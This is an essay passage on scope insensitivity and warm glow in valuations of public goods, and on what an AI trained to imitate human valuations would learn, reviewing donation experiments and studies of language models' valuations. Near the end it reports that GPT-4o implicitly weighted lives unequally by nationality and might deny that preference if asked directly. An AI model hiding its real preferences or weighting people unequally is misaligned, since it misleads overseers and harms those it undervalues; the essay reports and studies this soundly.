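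*Bundling Public with Private Goods* (Frackenpohl and Pönitzsch, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were willing to pay more for a private good and a public good as a bundle than for the two separately. A fixed glow from supporting the public good cannot explain this, since the buyer would get the same glow either way.

In *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices*, Poe regards such parallels between surveys and real purchases as a strength of surveys. He is right if the purpose of a survey is to predict what people would do. The parallels are less reassuring to a government that wants to know how much better off a programme would make people, because their purchases are inconsistent too.

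The private-good experiments tested parts and wholes, or the order of questions, so they help to explain the regular embedding in the Vancouver survey. They are less relevant to the flat averages in the bird survey, which are a more extreme pattern. None of the experiments compared quantities as far apart as one dessert and a hundred, and no result with juice or restaurant meals shows that people would produce flat averages when buying things for themselves.

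### Paying only for the act of giving

Null, in *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, describes a real experiment that resembles Bishop's thought experiment about grizzly bears, in which another donor cancels out a person's gift. In the real experiment, by Crumpler and Grossman (2008), each dollar that a participant gave to charity reduced the experimenters' own contribution by a dollar, so the charity received the same total whatever the participant did. More than half of the participants still gave some of their earnings from the experiment.

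These payments could not have done the charity any additional good. Some participants may have misunderstood the rules or wanted to look generous to the experimenters, but wanting to look generous counts as warm glow in Andreoni's broad sense. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some people will pay real money for the act of giving alone. It does not show that warm glow accounts for most of what people give when their gifts do make a difference.

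Taxes may be different, since Eckel, Grossman and Johnston found no warm glow from paying them. One experiment cannot rule out a small effect, and paying a tax in a laboratory may feel different from voting for one. Still, it is risky to use evidence from donations to explain people's answers to a survey about taxes.

### Gifts that do more good

When a sponsor matches donations, donors can do more good with the same money. To get a dollar to the charity, a donor pays 50 cents with a one-to-one match and 25 cents with a three-to-one match. People who want results should find the three-to-one match more attractive.

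In a field experiment, Karlan and List (2007) varied the match on donations to a non-profit organisation. According to Diederich and Goeschl's *Giving in a Large Economy* (2011), people in that experiment were more likely to give when giving was cheaper, but the effect was weak. In an appeal for public radio, Eckel and Grossman found that the subsidy rate had no detectable effect on whether people responded.

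A weak response to matching does not prove that donors are indifferent to results. Suppose a woman sets aside $50 for a charity and gives all of it whether the match is one-to-one or three-to-one, although the charity receives $100 in the first case and $200 in the second. She may care only about how much good her money does, and give the same amount because she has no more to give. Baron and Greene dealt with such mental budgets by asking about compensation instead of payment. Researchers can also fix the total gift and ask people how to divide it.

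Null studied 205 members of Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California, whose members regularly give time and money. Each person divided $100 from a research grant between their club and three development charities with similar missions: CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America. Null then kept the total for the three charities fixed and varied the match each would receive.

When donations to all three charities were matched dollar for dollar, 70 percent of participants gave something to each. In the next decision, the match per dollar given was 50 cents at one charity, $1 at another and $1.50 at the third. Someone who divided $60 equally would provide $120, including the matching funds, but could provide $150 by giving it all to the charity with the best match.

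Of the 146 people who had supported more than one charity at equal rates, only 11 moved everything to whichever of their chosen charities had the highest match. Another 62 moved part of their gift towards a higher match, 23 moved money towards a lower one, and 44 changed nothing. Those 44 may have been confused or making little effort. The other participants gave up more than $3,600 in matching funds over two decisions, or almost 25 percent of the amount they were giving.

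A fixed giving budget cannot explain this loss, since nobody could change the total. The usual form of warm glow cannot explain it either. If the glow depends only on how much a person gives altogether, she gets the same glow wherever the money goes, so even a slight concern for the poor should lead her to choose the best match. Null therefore assumes that donors get a separate glow from each charity, which weakens as the gift to that charity grows. Donors then have a reason to give a little to several charities. This taste for variety is quite different from Kahneman and Knetsch's moral satisfaction.

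Participants might also have spread their gifts to reduce the risk of backing a bad charity. To test this, Null gave each of the three charities an independent 20 percent chance of not receiving its matching funds. People who dislike risk should then divide their money more equally. Among those who had responded to the match without moving all their money, 18 divided it more equally, while 23 either showed no aversion to the added risk or seemed to welcome it. The rest were harder to classify. Overall, Null estimates that warm glow explains about two-thirds of the splitting and risk aversion explains the rest.

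The estimate attributes to warm glow whatever risk aversion does not explain, but a preference for equal shares is at least one other possible explanation. More than 80 percent of the people who supported several charities had begun by dividing their money equally among them. Null notes that people use the same rule when they choose funds for their retirement savings, where warm glow from giving cannot be the reason. A donor who likes equal shares, and adjusts them a little when the match changes, would give in much the same way as one who gets a separate warm glow from each charity.

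Null also tested whether people would pay to learn where their money would do the most good. One charity would receive a match of $3 for every dollar and the other two $1.50, but participants did not know which charity had the higher match. They could find out by giving up $5 of their gift, and only 40 percent were willing to.

For a donor who thinks the charities are equally good, the information is worth buying if she is giving more than $20. Buying it raises what each dollar provides, including the match, from an average of $3 to $4, but leaves her $5 less to give. Someone with $50 would provide $180 with the information, compared with an average of $150 without it. About half of the participants had chosen to give either $50 or $100, so at least that many could have provided more by buying the information, and some of them declined to buy it.

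Nyborg's duty-oriented donors have a motive for avoiding information, but it cannot have mattered much here because the total was already fixed. People may have refused because they were indifferent to results, or because they were reluctant to spend charity money on anything except charity.

Another experiment in the same study let donors restrict their gifts to particular programmes within a charity, and total giving rose by 8 percent. More than half of those who gave more then agreed to let the charity reallocate the money. Donors who wanted control because they distrusted the charity's judgement would be expected to refuse. Null takes this as a sign that those who agreed had enjoyed choosing, whatever happened to the money afterwards.

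### A tonne of carbon

Limiting climate change is the closest real case to a public good so large that one person's contribution makes no visible difference. Diederich and Goeschl ran a field experiment on this in 2010 with 2,440 members of a German internet panel. Each participant chose between a cash prize and the permanent removal of one emissions allowance from the European trading system, which lowered the legal limit on emissions by one tonne of carbon dioxide. The prize varied at random from €2 to €100.

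The size of the prize had little influence. Each additional euro reduced the probability of choosing the tonne by about 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 10 points over the whole range if the effect was constant. The price elasticity was −0.25, so a 10 percent increase in the prize reduced the share of people choosing the tonne by about 2.5 percent. Education, feelings of guilt and responsibility, and the weather explained the choices better than the size of the prize did.

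A fixed giving budget should have made people more sensitive to the size of the prize, not less. Someone who allows herself €30 for good causes would give up a €20 prize for the tonne but keep an €80 one.

Allowances cost about €15 at the time. A participant who wanted to cut emissions as much as possible should therefore have taken any prize well above €15 and used it to retire several allowances, such as six with a €100 prize. People who passed up a large prize to retire a single tonne gave up a chance to cut emissions further, provided they knew the price and how to buy allowances. Many probably did not, since the experiment told them neither. The choices fit a person who decides that cutting emissions is the right thing to do and gives little thought to the terms. She could be doing it because it feels good or to express an attitude.

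The experiment varied the price of one tonne but not the number of tonnes, so it did not test scope. It would have done so if it had offered one tonne to some people and 10 to others, at the same range of prizes. The stakes were also lower than they look, because each choice had only a 1 in 50 chance of taking effect, so giving up €100 cost €2 on average. Null carried out only one decision by one person at each club meeting, so any particular decision was even less likely to count.

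Economists defend such lotteries by arguing that a choice matters only if it takes effect, so people should choose as though it will. This reasoning is sound for a restaurant voucher but weaker for a good cause, because a person can feel generous as soon as she chooses, even though she will probably never have to pay. These experiments reduce the opportunity to feel generous without paying, but they don't eliminate it. Chung's real donations are stronger in this respect because one of each participant's two answers was certain to count.

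People respond weakly to matching and to the price of carbon, so the absence of real payment is unlikely to fully explain flat survey answers. These results are also closer to the original question than those with meals and pens, because they involve good causes. But they show that people give little weight to how much good each unit of money does. Someone could do that and still pay more for a larger programme, as Chung's donors did.

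A direct test would use two separate groups of people who had earned some money and would definitely have to pay. Each person would divide a fixed sum between saving birds and another good cause, with 2,000 birds at stake for one group and 200,000 for the other. If both groups gave the same share to the birds, neither the chance to feel good without paying nor a limited giving budget could explain the result.

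## What an AI that imitates human valuations would learn

Suppose an agency chooses which programmes to fund using an AI system trained to reproduce the valuations of public goods that people state or act on. Based on the bird survey, the system would value saving 200,000 birds about a tenth more than saving 2,000. Whether that valuation is wrong depends on why people gave those answers and on what the valuation should measure.

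### Three standards for a price

If the price should match what people would pay, $88 for 200,000 birds is right as long as the average household would really give up $88 a year. An AI that meets this standard can predict donations and tax referendums, even if donors and voters ignore quantity.

The price could instead match what people would endorse after comparing the options. Someone who offers $88 for the large programme might see the small one beside it and decide that the large one deserves ten times as much as the small one. By this standard, at least one of the original amounts was a mistake, and an AI that copied both would repeat it.

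Impartial value is a more demanding standard. It gives every bird the same weight, whoever pays and however the question is worded, so 200,000 birds count for 100 times as much as 2,000. It fixes this ratio but not the value of one bird. People can reject this standard for birds, since someone who cares about the survival of the flock has no reason to count each bird equally. It is harder to reject for human lives, because few people would openly argue that the thousandth person saved matters less than the first.

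### Copying amounts and inferring preferences

An AI that copies stated amounts learns to predict the number a person would write down. That may be good enough when the new question closely resembles the old ones. For a programme 1,000 times larger than any in the survey, though, the AI needs some account of why people answered as they did. An AI that infers preferences looks for something people want that would explain their answers and choices, then works out what it implies for the new case.

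Language models can infer some preferences that nobody has published. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories varied in income, age at death and other details. The researchers questioned the model before they published the human results, so it could not have copied them.

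The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model correctly identified the majority preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. The dollar values its choices implied for a longer life and for hardship at work were within 50 percent of the human values.

This is good evidence that a model can learn trade-offs as well as amounts. But the model and the human respondents always compared two lives side by side, and the ages at death ranged only from 60 to 90. The study also measured success by agreement with people, so if people really neglect quantity, a model that does well on such a test will neglect it too.

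### What each explanation implies

If people are buying moral satisfaction, the $80 they offer to save birds is what they would give for that feeling. An AI that copies the amount may predict donations correctly, but it learns almost nothing about the value of birds. Acting on that amount may not even serve the people the AI imitates, because, as Interis and Haab warned about governments, perhaps nobody gets the feeling when the money has already been collected. And if respondents get the feeling just by naming an amount, the copied amount is also higher than what they would pay.

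Inferring what people want helps only if they want something besides the warm glow. Even an AI that did this perfectly would find no concern for birds in a pure egoist, who pays only for that feeling. If people have mixed motives, the AI could separate out the part of the payment that rises with the number of birds. In the bird survey, that part is only about $8 of the $88.

On the attitude view, $80 is a rating expressed in dollars. It would have been different if the question had suggested another figure, just as the museum visitors' offers for seabirds changed with the figure suggested to them. An AI that treats such ratings as prices could be wrong even about what people would pay. The ratings also can't be meaningfully added together, any more than two films' star ratings can.

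Asking people to compare options may reveal a concern for quantity that doesn't show when they value each option separately. However, a choice between saving 2,000 and 200,000 birds shows only which option people prefer. Nearly everyone would choose the larger number, whether they thought it 10 percent better or 100 times better. To learn the size of the difference, the system needs to see how people trade birds against something else, such as how many birds they would give up to protect a wetland.

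Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers to the same question. A rater who reads two replies about 2,000 birds never has to consider 200,000, so these choices differ from the comparison that the attitude view recommends. Relying on comparisons also means assuming that they reveal what people care about, an assumption the NOAA panel doubted.

If faulty surveys explain why payments ignore scale, the AI learns the faults along with the values. For example, respondents who estimated the cost of wire netting would teach it the price of netting. More answers to the same questionnaire would only make it more confident. The remedy is to collect better data, using surveys with clear descriptions, believable programmes and a tax that people expect to pay.

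Better data may still fall well short of the impartial standard. The survey on one wilderness area and all 57 gave a scope elasticity of 0.44. If that elasticity applied to birds, people would pay about 7.6 times as much to save 100 times as many. An AI that learned this ratio might correctly predict what people would pay, but the impartial standard requires a ratio of 100, which is about 13 times as large.

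If people really do value each additional bird less than the last, the AI's valuations match what they would pay, and they would stand by those valuations after comparing the programmes. The valuations are wrong only by the impartial standard. The developer then has to decide whether the AI should respect what people want or correct it, and better surveys cannot settle that.

### Adding separate answers

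An AI that learned only the survey's averages could misjudge which programmes to fund. It would value two programmes that each save 2,000 birds at $80 each, or $160 in total, and a single programme that saves 200,000 birds at $88. If the agency could afford either the two smaller programmes or the larger one, but not both, the AI would recommend saving 4,000 birds instead of 200,000.

Sampling error does not explain this ranking. The survey's standard deviations give a 95 percent interval of about $25 to $119 for the gap between $160 and $88. The medians, $50 and $25, rank the options the same way.

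No respondent said that two small programmes were worth $160. If the AI treated them as one programme for 4,000 birds and assumed a constant elasticity, it would value them at about $81. Dividing the large programme into 100 small ones would raise its apparent value from $88 to $8,000 without saving any more birds. Anyone seeking money from the agency would therefore have a reason to submit many small proposals.

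The explanations differ on what is wrong with the $160. If each small programme gives people a fresh feeling of satisfaction, $160 may correctly measure two of those feelings, though it is a poor guide to saving birds. If the answers express attitudes, the sum has no clear meaning. If people value additional birds less, the sum is too high because it counts the second programme as though the first did not exist.

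An AI could avoid this error by valuing whole sets of programmes together. But it would then face the problem of inference again, because it would need to know what people would pay for combinations nobody has asked them about.

### Two curves through the same answers

Copying human valuations gives the AI even less guidance when a programme is far larger than any in the survey. If the AI had to value saving 200 million birds, for example, the programme would have to cover many bird populations, because the Central Flyway has only about 8.5 million waterfowl.

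One way to extend the survey is to assume that each household pays a fixed sum plus a constant amount per bird:

W = 79.92 + 0.0000404 × N,

where W is the household's WTP in dollars and N is the number of birds. This is how someone would pay who wanted a warm glow and also valued every bird equally. Another way is to assume a power law, in which each doubling of the number of birds raises WTP by the same percentage:

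W = 80 × (N / 2,000)^0.0207.

| Birds saved | Average answer | Fixed sum plus an amount per bird | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $81 | $84 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $88 | $88 |
| 200 million | not asked | about $8,200 | about $100 |

Both curves pass exactly through $80 and $88. The middle group's average has a standard error of about $8, which is too large to show which curve fits better. But at 200 million birds, the two curves' predictions differ by a factor of about 80.

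The $8,200 estimate is unreliable even if the first formula has the right shape. It depends on the $8 gap between the smallest and largest programmes, and extending that gap's 95 percent interval to 200 million birds gives a range of about −$21,000 to +$37,000. The power law is less sensitive to sampling error, but only because it assumes payments keep rising slowly.

An AI that copied the survey would still have to choose a curve, and its developers might not notice the choice. The first curve is more plausible if people have mixed motives but care equally about each additional bird, and the second if they respond weakly to large numbers or value each additional bird less. These explanations make similar predictions for 200,000 birds but very different ones for 200 million.

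### One household's payment and a government's total

Willingness to pay cannot exceed what a person can afford. Even someone who valued every bird equally would have to stop paying more at some point, so an AI that copies one person's payments will learn a curve that flattens for large enough outcomes, whatever that person cares about. This limit does not explain the flat answers in the bird survey, since most households can afford $88 a year, but it matters for much larger outcomes.

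A government adds up payments from many households, as the survey of the Gulf of Mexico spill did. If the shoppers in the bird survey had been typical of 100 million households, the total for 2,000 birds would have been $8 billion, or $4 million per bird. The total for 200,000 birds would have been $8.8 billion, or $44,000 per bird, so the additional 198,000 birds would have been worth about $4,000 each.

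These figures cannot all be right if every bird has the same value, but the impartial standard does not determine which to correct. The AI greatly undervalues the large programme if each bird is worth $4 million, and greatly overvalues the small one if each is worth $44,000. Flat payments therefore show that the ratio between the programmes' values is wrong by the impartial standard, but not that people care too little about large problems.

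For goods that people use themselves, the total can grow with scale even when individual payments don't. A programme that cleans the air in 10 towns benefits more households than one that cleans it in a single town, and each household can pay for its own air. With passive-use value, the same households are asked to pay for 2,000 birds or 200,000, so when their individual payments don't grow with scale, the total doesn't either.

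An agency with a fixed budget may not need to know what anyone would pay. If two programmes cost the same and differ only in the number of birds saved, it can compare those numbers directly. An AI that used household payments to make that choice would introduce an error the agency could easily have avoided.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI could not find the right explanation by studying human behaviour, however capable it was and however much behaviour it studied. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a decision procedure, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and for any set of actions and any reward function, some decision procedure would produce those actions from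 that reward function.

Three people with different values could give the same answers to every question, including the flat answers about birds. One hardly cares about birds beyond the first 2,000 and says so accurately. Another values every bird equally, but her mental habits flatten her answers. The third wants birds to die but consistently acts against her own wishes.

Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the decision procedure. Some absurd explanations are simple by this measure, such as that people want to do exactly what they do, or that they want nothing and just follow a fixed rule. Reversing both a person's wants and her decision procedure also gives the same behaviour and adds hardly any complexity.

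A sensible explanation is probably more complicated, because it must specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To correct for this, an AI would need to know how large the effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Correcting the bird survey would require similar knowledge, since the right amount for 200,000 birds might be $100 or $8,000.

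The paper conjectures that sensible explanations are more complicated, and supports this with informal arguments. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. But the basic point does not depend on these details, because no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish people who behave identically.

Developers always make some assumption about how people decide, and many methods for inferring preferences assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors. Under that assumption, the fact that 855 shoppers gave about the same answers however many birds were at stake is strong evidence that additional birds hardly matter to them. A system that allowed for people systematically neglecting quantity could conclude the opposite from the same answers.

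Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions that an AI needs "normative" because they determine which behaviour counts as a mistake. One such assumption is that people's comparisons are more trustworthy than their separate answers. Many people would accept it, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that humans often agree about when someone is being irrational. A developer can therefore build this assumption in, but cannot expect the AI to discover from behaviour alone that it is the right one.

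### How models rate sums of money

Experiments suggest that language models also respond more to quantity when they can compare amounts. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The researchers fitted curves to the ratings, with an exponent that works like a scope elasticity.

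When a model rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. A win 60 times as large raises the rating by only about 4 percent at the lowest exponent and makes it about 4.5 times as high at the highest, which is still far from proportional.

Two of the models also rated all the amounts together in one prompt, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. When they rated one amount at a time but could see their previous ratings, their average exponents were in between, at 0.34 to 0.56. They showed the same pattern in a second experiment, about percentage changes in share prices.

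Moral satisfaction cannot explain these flat ratings, because winning a gamble does no good to anyone else. A missing reference point is a more likely explanation. A model shown only a £2 win has no information about the largest prize, £12, and so no basis for reserving the top of the scale for a bigger win. Kahneman's comparison is with people who judge the loudness of a tone without a reference tone, which is a similar situation. Rating everything in one list may also lead a model to spread its answers across the scale, but the results when previous ratings were visible suggest that the list format is not the whole explanation.

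Most of the models were much more sensitive to quantity when they chose between a gamble and a sure amount. Five of the nine took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and no more than 10 percent of the time when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B picked the better option less reliably. GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54 percent of the time even when its average payoff was lower, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely took it. The models always saw two options side by side, so the experiment does not show how they would respond to an amount they saw alone.

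Even good choices about bets are weak evidence of how a model would value lives. Textbooks contain many worked examples of bets, and a model can compare small cash prizes with simple arithmetic. Decisions about lives may involve moral rules, refusals to compare, or preferences for some groups over others. The cash amounts differed by a factor of 60, whereas accidents and disasters can kill anywhere from one person to millions.

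Flat ratings also mean different things for money and for lives. A second £10 may reasonably please a person less than the first, but a second person would lose just as much by dying as the first. A flattening curve is harmless as a description of feelings about money, but by the impartial standard it would be a serious error in a system that decides whom to save.

### A referendum for language models

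No published study seems to have put the bird question to the language models of 2026. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) reports the closest substitute, an experiment that gave six models a published survey about river and lake quality. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a programme that would cost it a set tax, between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. Each vote was a separate draw.

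Some older or smaller models barely responded to the price. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first votes for a household earning $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 percent of the time at that price. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, voted yes less often as the price rose. They also passed every scope test that the researchers could score.

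These tests checked only whether WTP moved in the right direction. The study's estimates can also be used to check how much it moved, because one set of programmes covered the household's own watershed and another covered a region about 25 times as large that included it. The table shows estimated annual WTP for a household earning $75,000, alongside average estimates from the human survey.

| | One-level improvement, own watershed | One-level improvement, whole region | Minimum standard, own watershed | Minimum standard, whole region |
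|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 | $1,220 | $1,058 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 | $1,184 | $1,747 |
| Human respondents | $316 | $300 | $217 | $207 |

For the one-level improvement, both models' estimated willingness to pay rises about 27 percent when the area is 25 times larger, a scope elasticity of about 0.07. For the minimum standard, Terra's elasticity is 0.12. Sonnet 5's estimate falls, but Alexander and Kling found none of its reversals at this income statistically significant. The human averages are also about the same for the region and the local watershed. The newest models were therefore about as unresponsive to area as people were, but their willingness to pay was several times higher.

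It may be reasonable for payments to barely rise with the area covered. Households swim and fish near home, so most of what they would pay may be for local water. An adviser who took this into account would recommend paying only a little more for the whole region. The same reasoning would not apply to a programme that saves lives in distant countries, because most of the benefit goes to people outside the paying household.

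Alexander and Kling warn that a model could pass their tests with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income, reduced with distance. The model may also have learned from published research what a scope test should show. The tests were also lenient because they did not score comparisons in which most votes for both programmes were still yes at $3,000.

The amount also depended on how the researchers asked. When they asked four older models to name the highest acceptable tax, Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted yes at $3,000 every time. Letting the models reason first multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found similar instability with hotel rooms. Their models' choices generally implied a higher willingness to pay than a human benchmark.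 The amounts rose when the prompt described a business traveller and fell when it described a student. Some adjustment is sensible when the customer changes, but an agency that wants a single price for a public good would have to decide whom the model should advise.

### How models trade off lives

*Utility Engineering* (2025) studied trade-offs over lives more directly. The researchers repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, including different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and estimated a utility score for each outcome from the choices. The scores often closely followed the curve

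U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives and a and b are constants for each group of people. On this curve, every tenfold increase adds the same amount of utility. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 lives is worth as much as going from 20,000 to 200,000, although the second step saves ten times as many additional people.

If a is positive, a model that followed this curve would still choose to save more people from the same group, since 200,000 lives score higher than 2,000. The curvature would matter if the model used these scores to weigh risks. A rescue certain to save 2,000 people would then score the same as an even chance of saving either 20 or 200,000, although the risky plan would save about 100,000 people on average.

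*Utility Engineering* reports that larger models come closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, which makes this concern more plausible. But its examples of gambles involve sums of money and elections, and models might apply a different rule to gambles whose outcomes are numbers of lives.

The same method found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny such a preference if asked directly. This result does not resemble the purchase of moral satisfaction, and it violates the impartial standard even when the number of lives is small. An AI can therefore misjudge the value of outcomes by giving people unequal weight as well as by responding too little to numbers. A scope test within one country would not detect the unequal weighting.

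Later evidence suggests that these rankings may not motivate models in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated how seven models rank political policies and numbers of lives saved in groups defined by nationality, religion or species. The rankings predicted about 94 percent of the choices the researchers had held back. The models then did writing tasks and were promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best.

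If the models had been motivated by their rankings, they should have written better when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly. Other models, acting as judges, preferred that work in only 51.2 percent of decided comparisons, which is consistent with chance. The judges could detect differences in quality, since they preferred work written after direct appeals to work hard 76.8 percent of the time. A model's choices about lives are therefore weak evidence that it will pursue those outcomes elsewhere. The choices matter more if an agency asks the model to choose between life-saving programmes, because its answer can then affect who is saved even if it isn't motivated to do anything more than answer.
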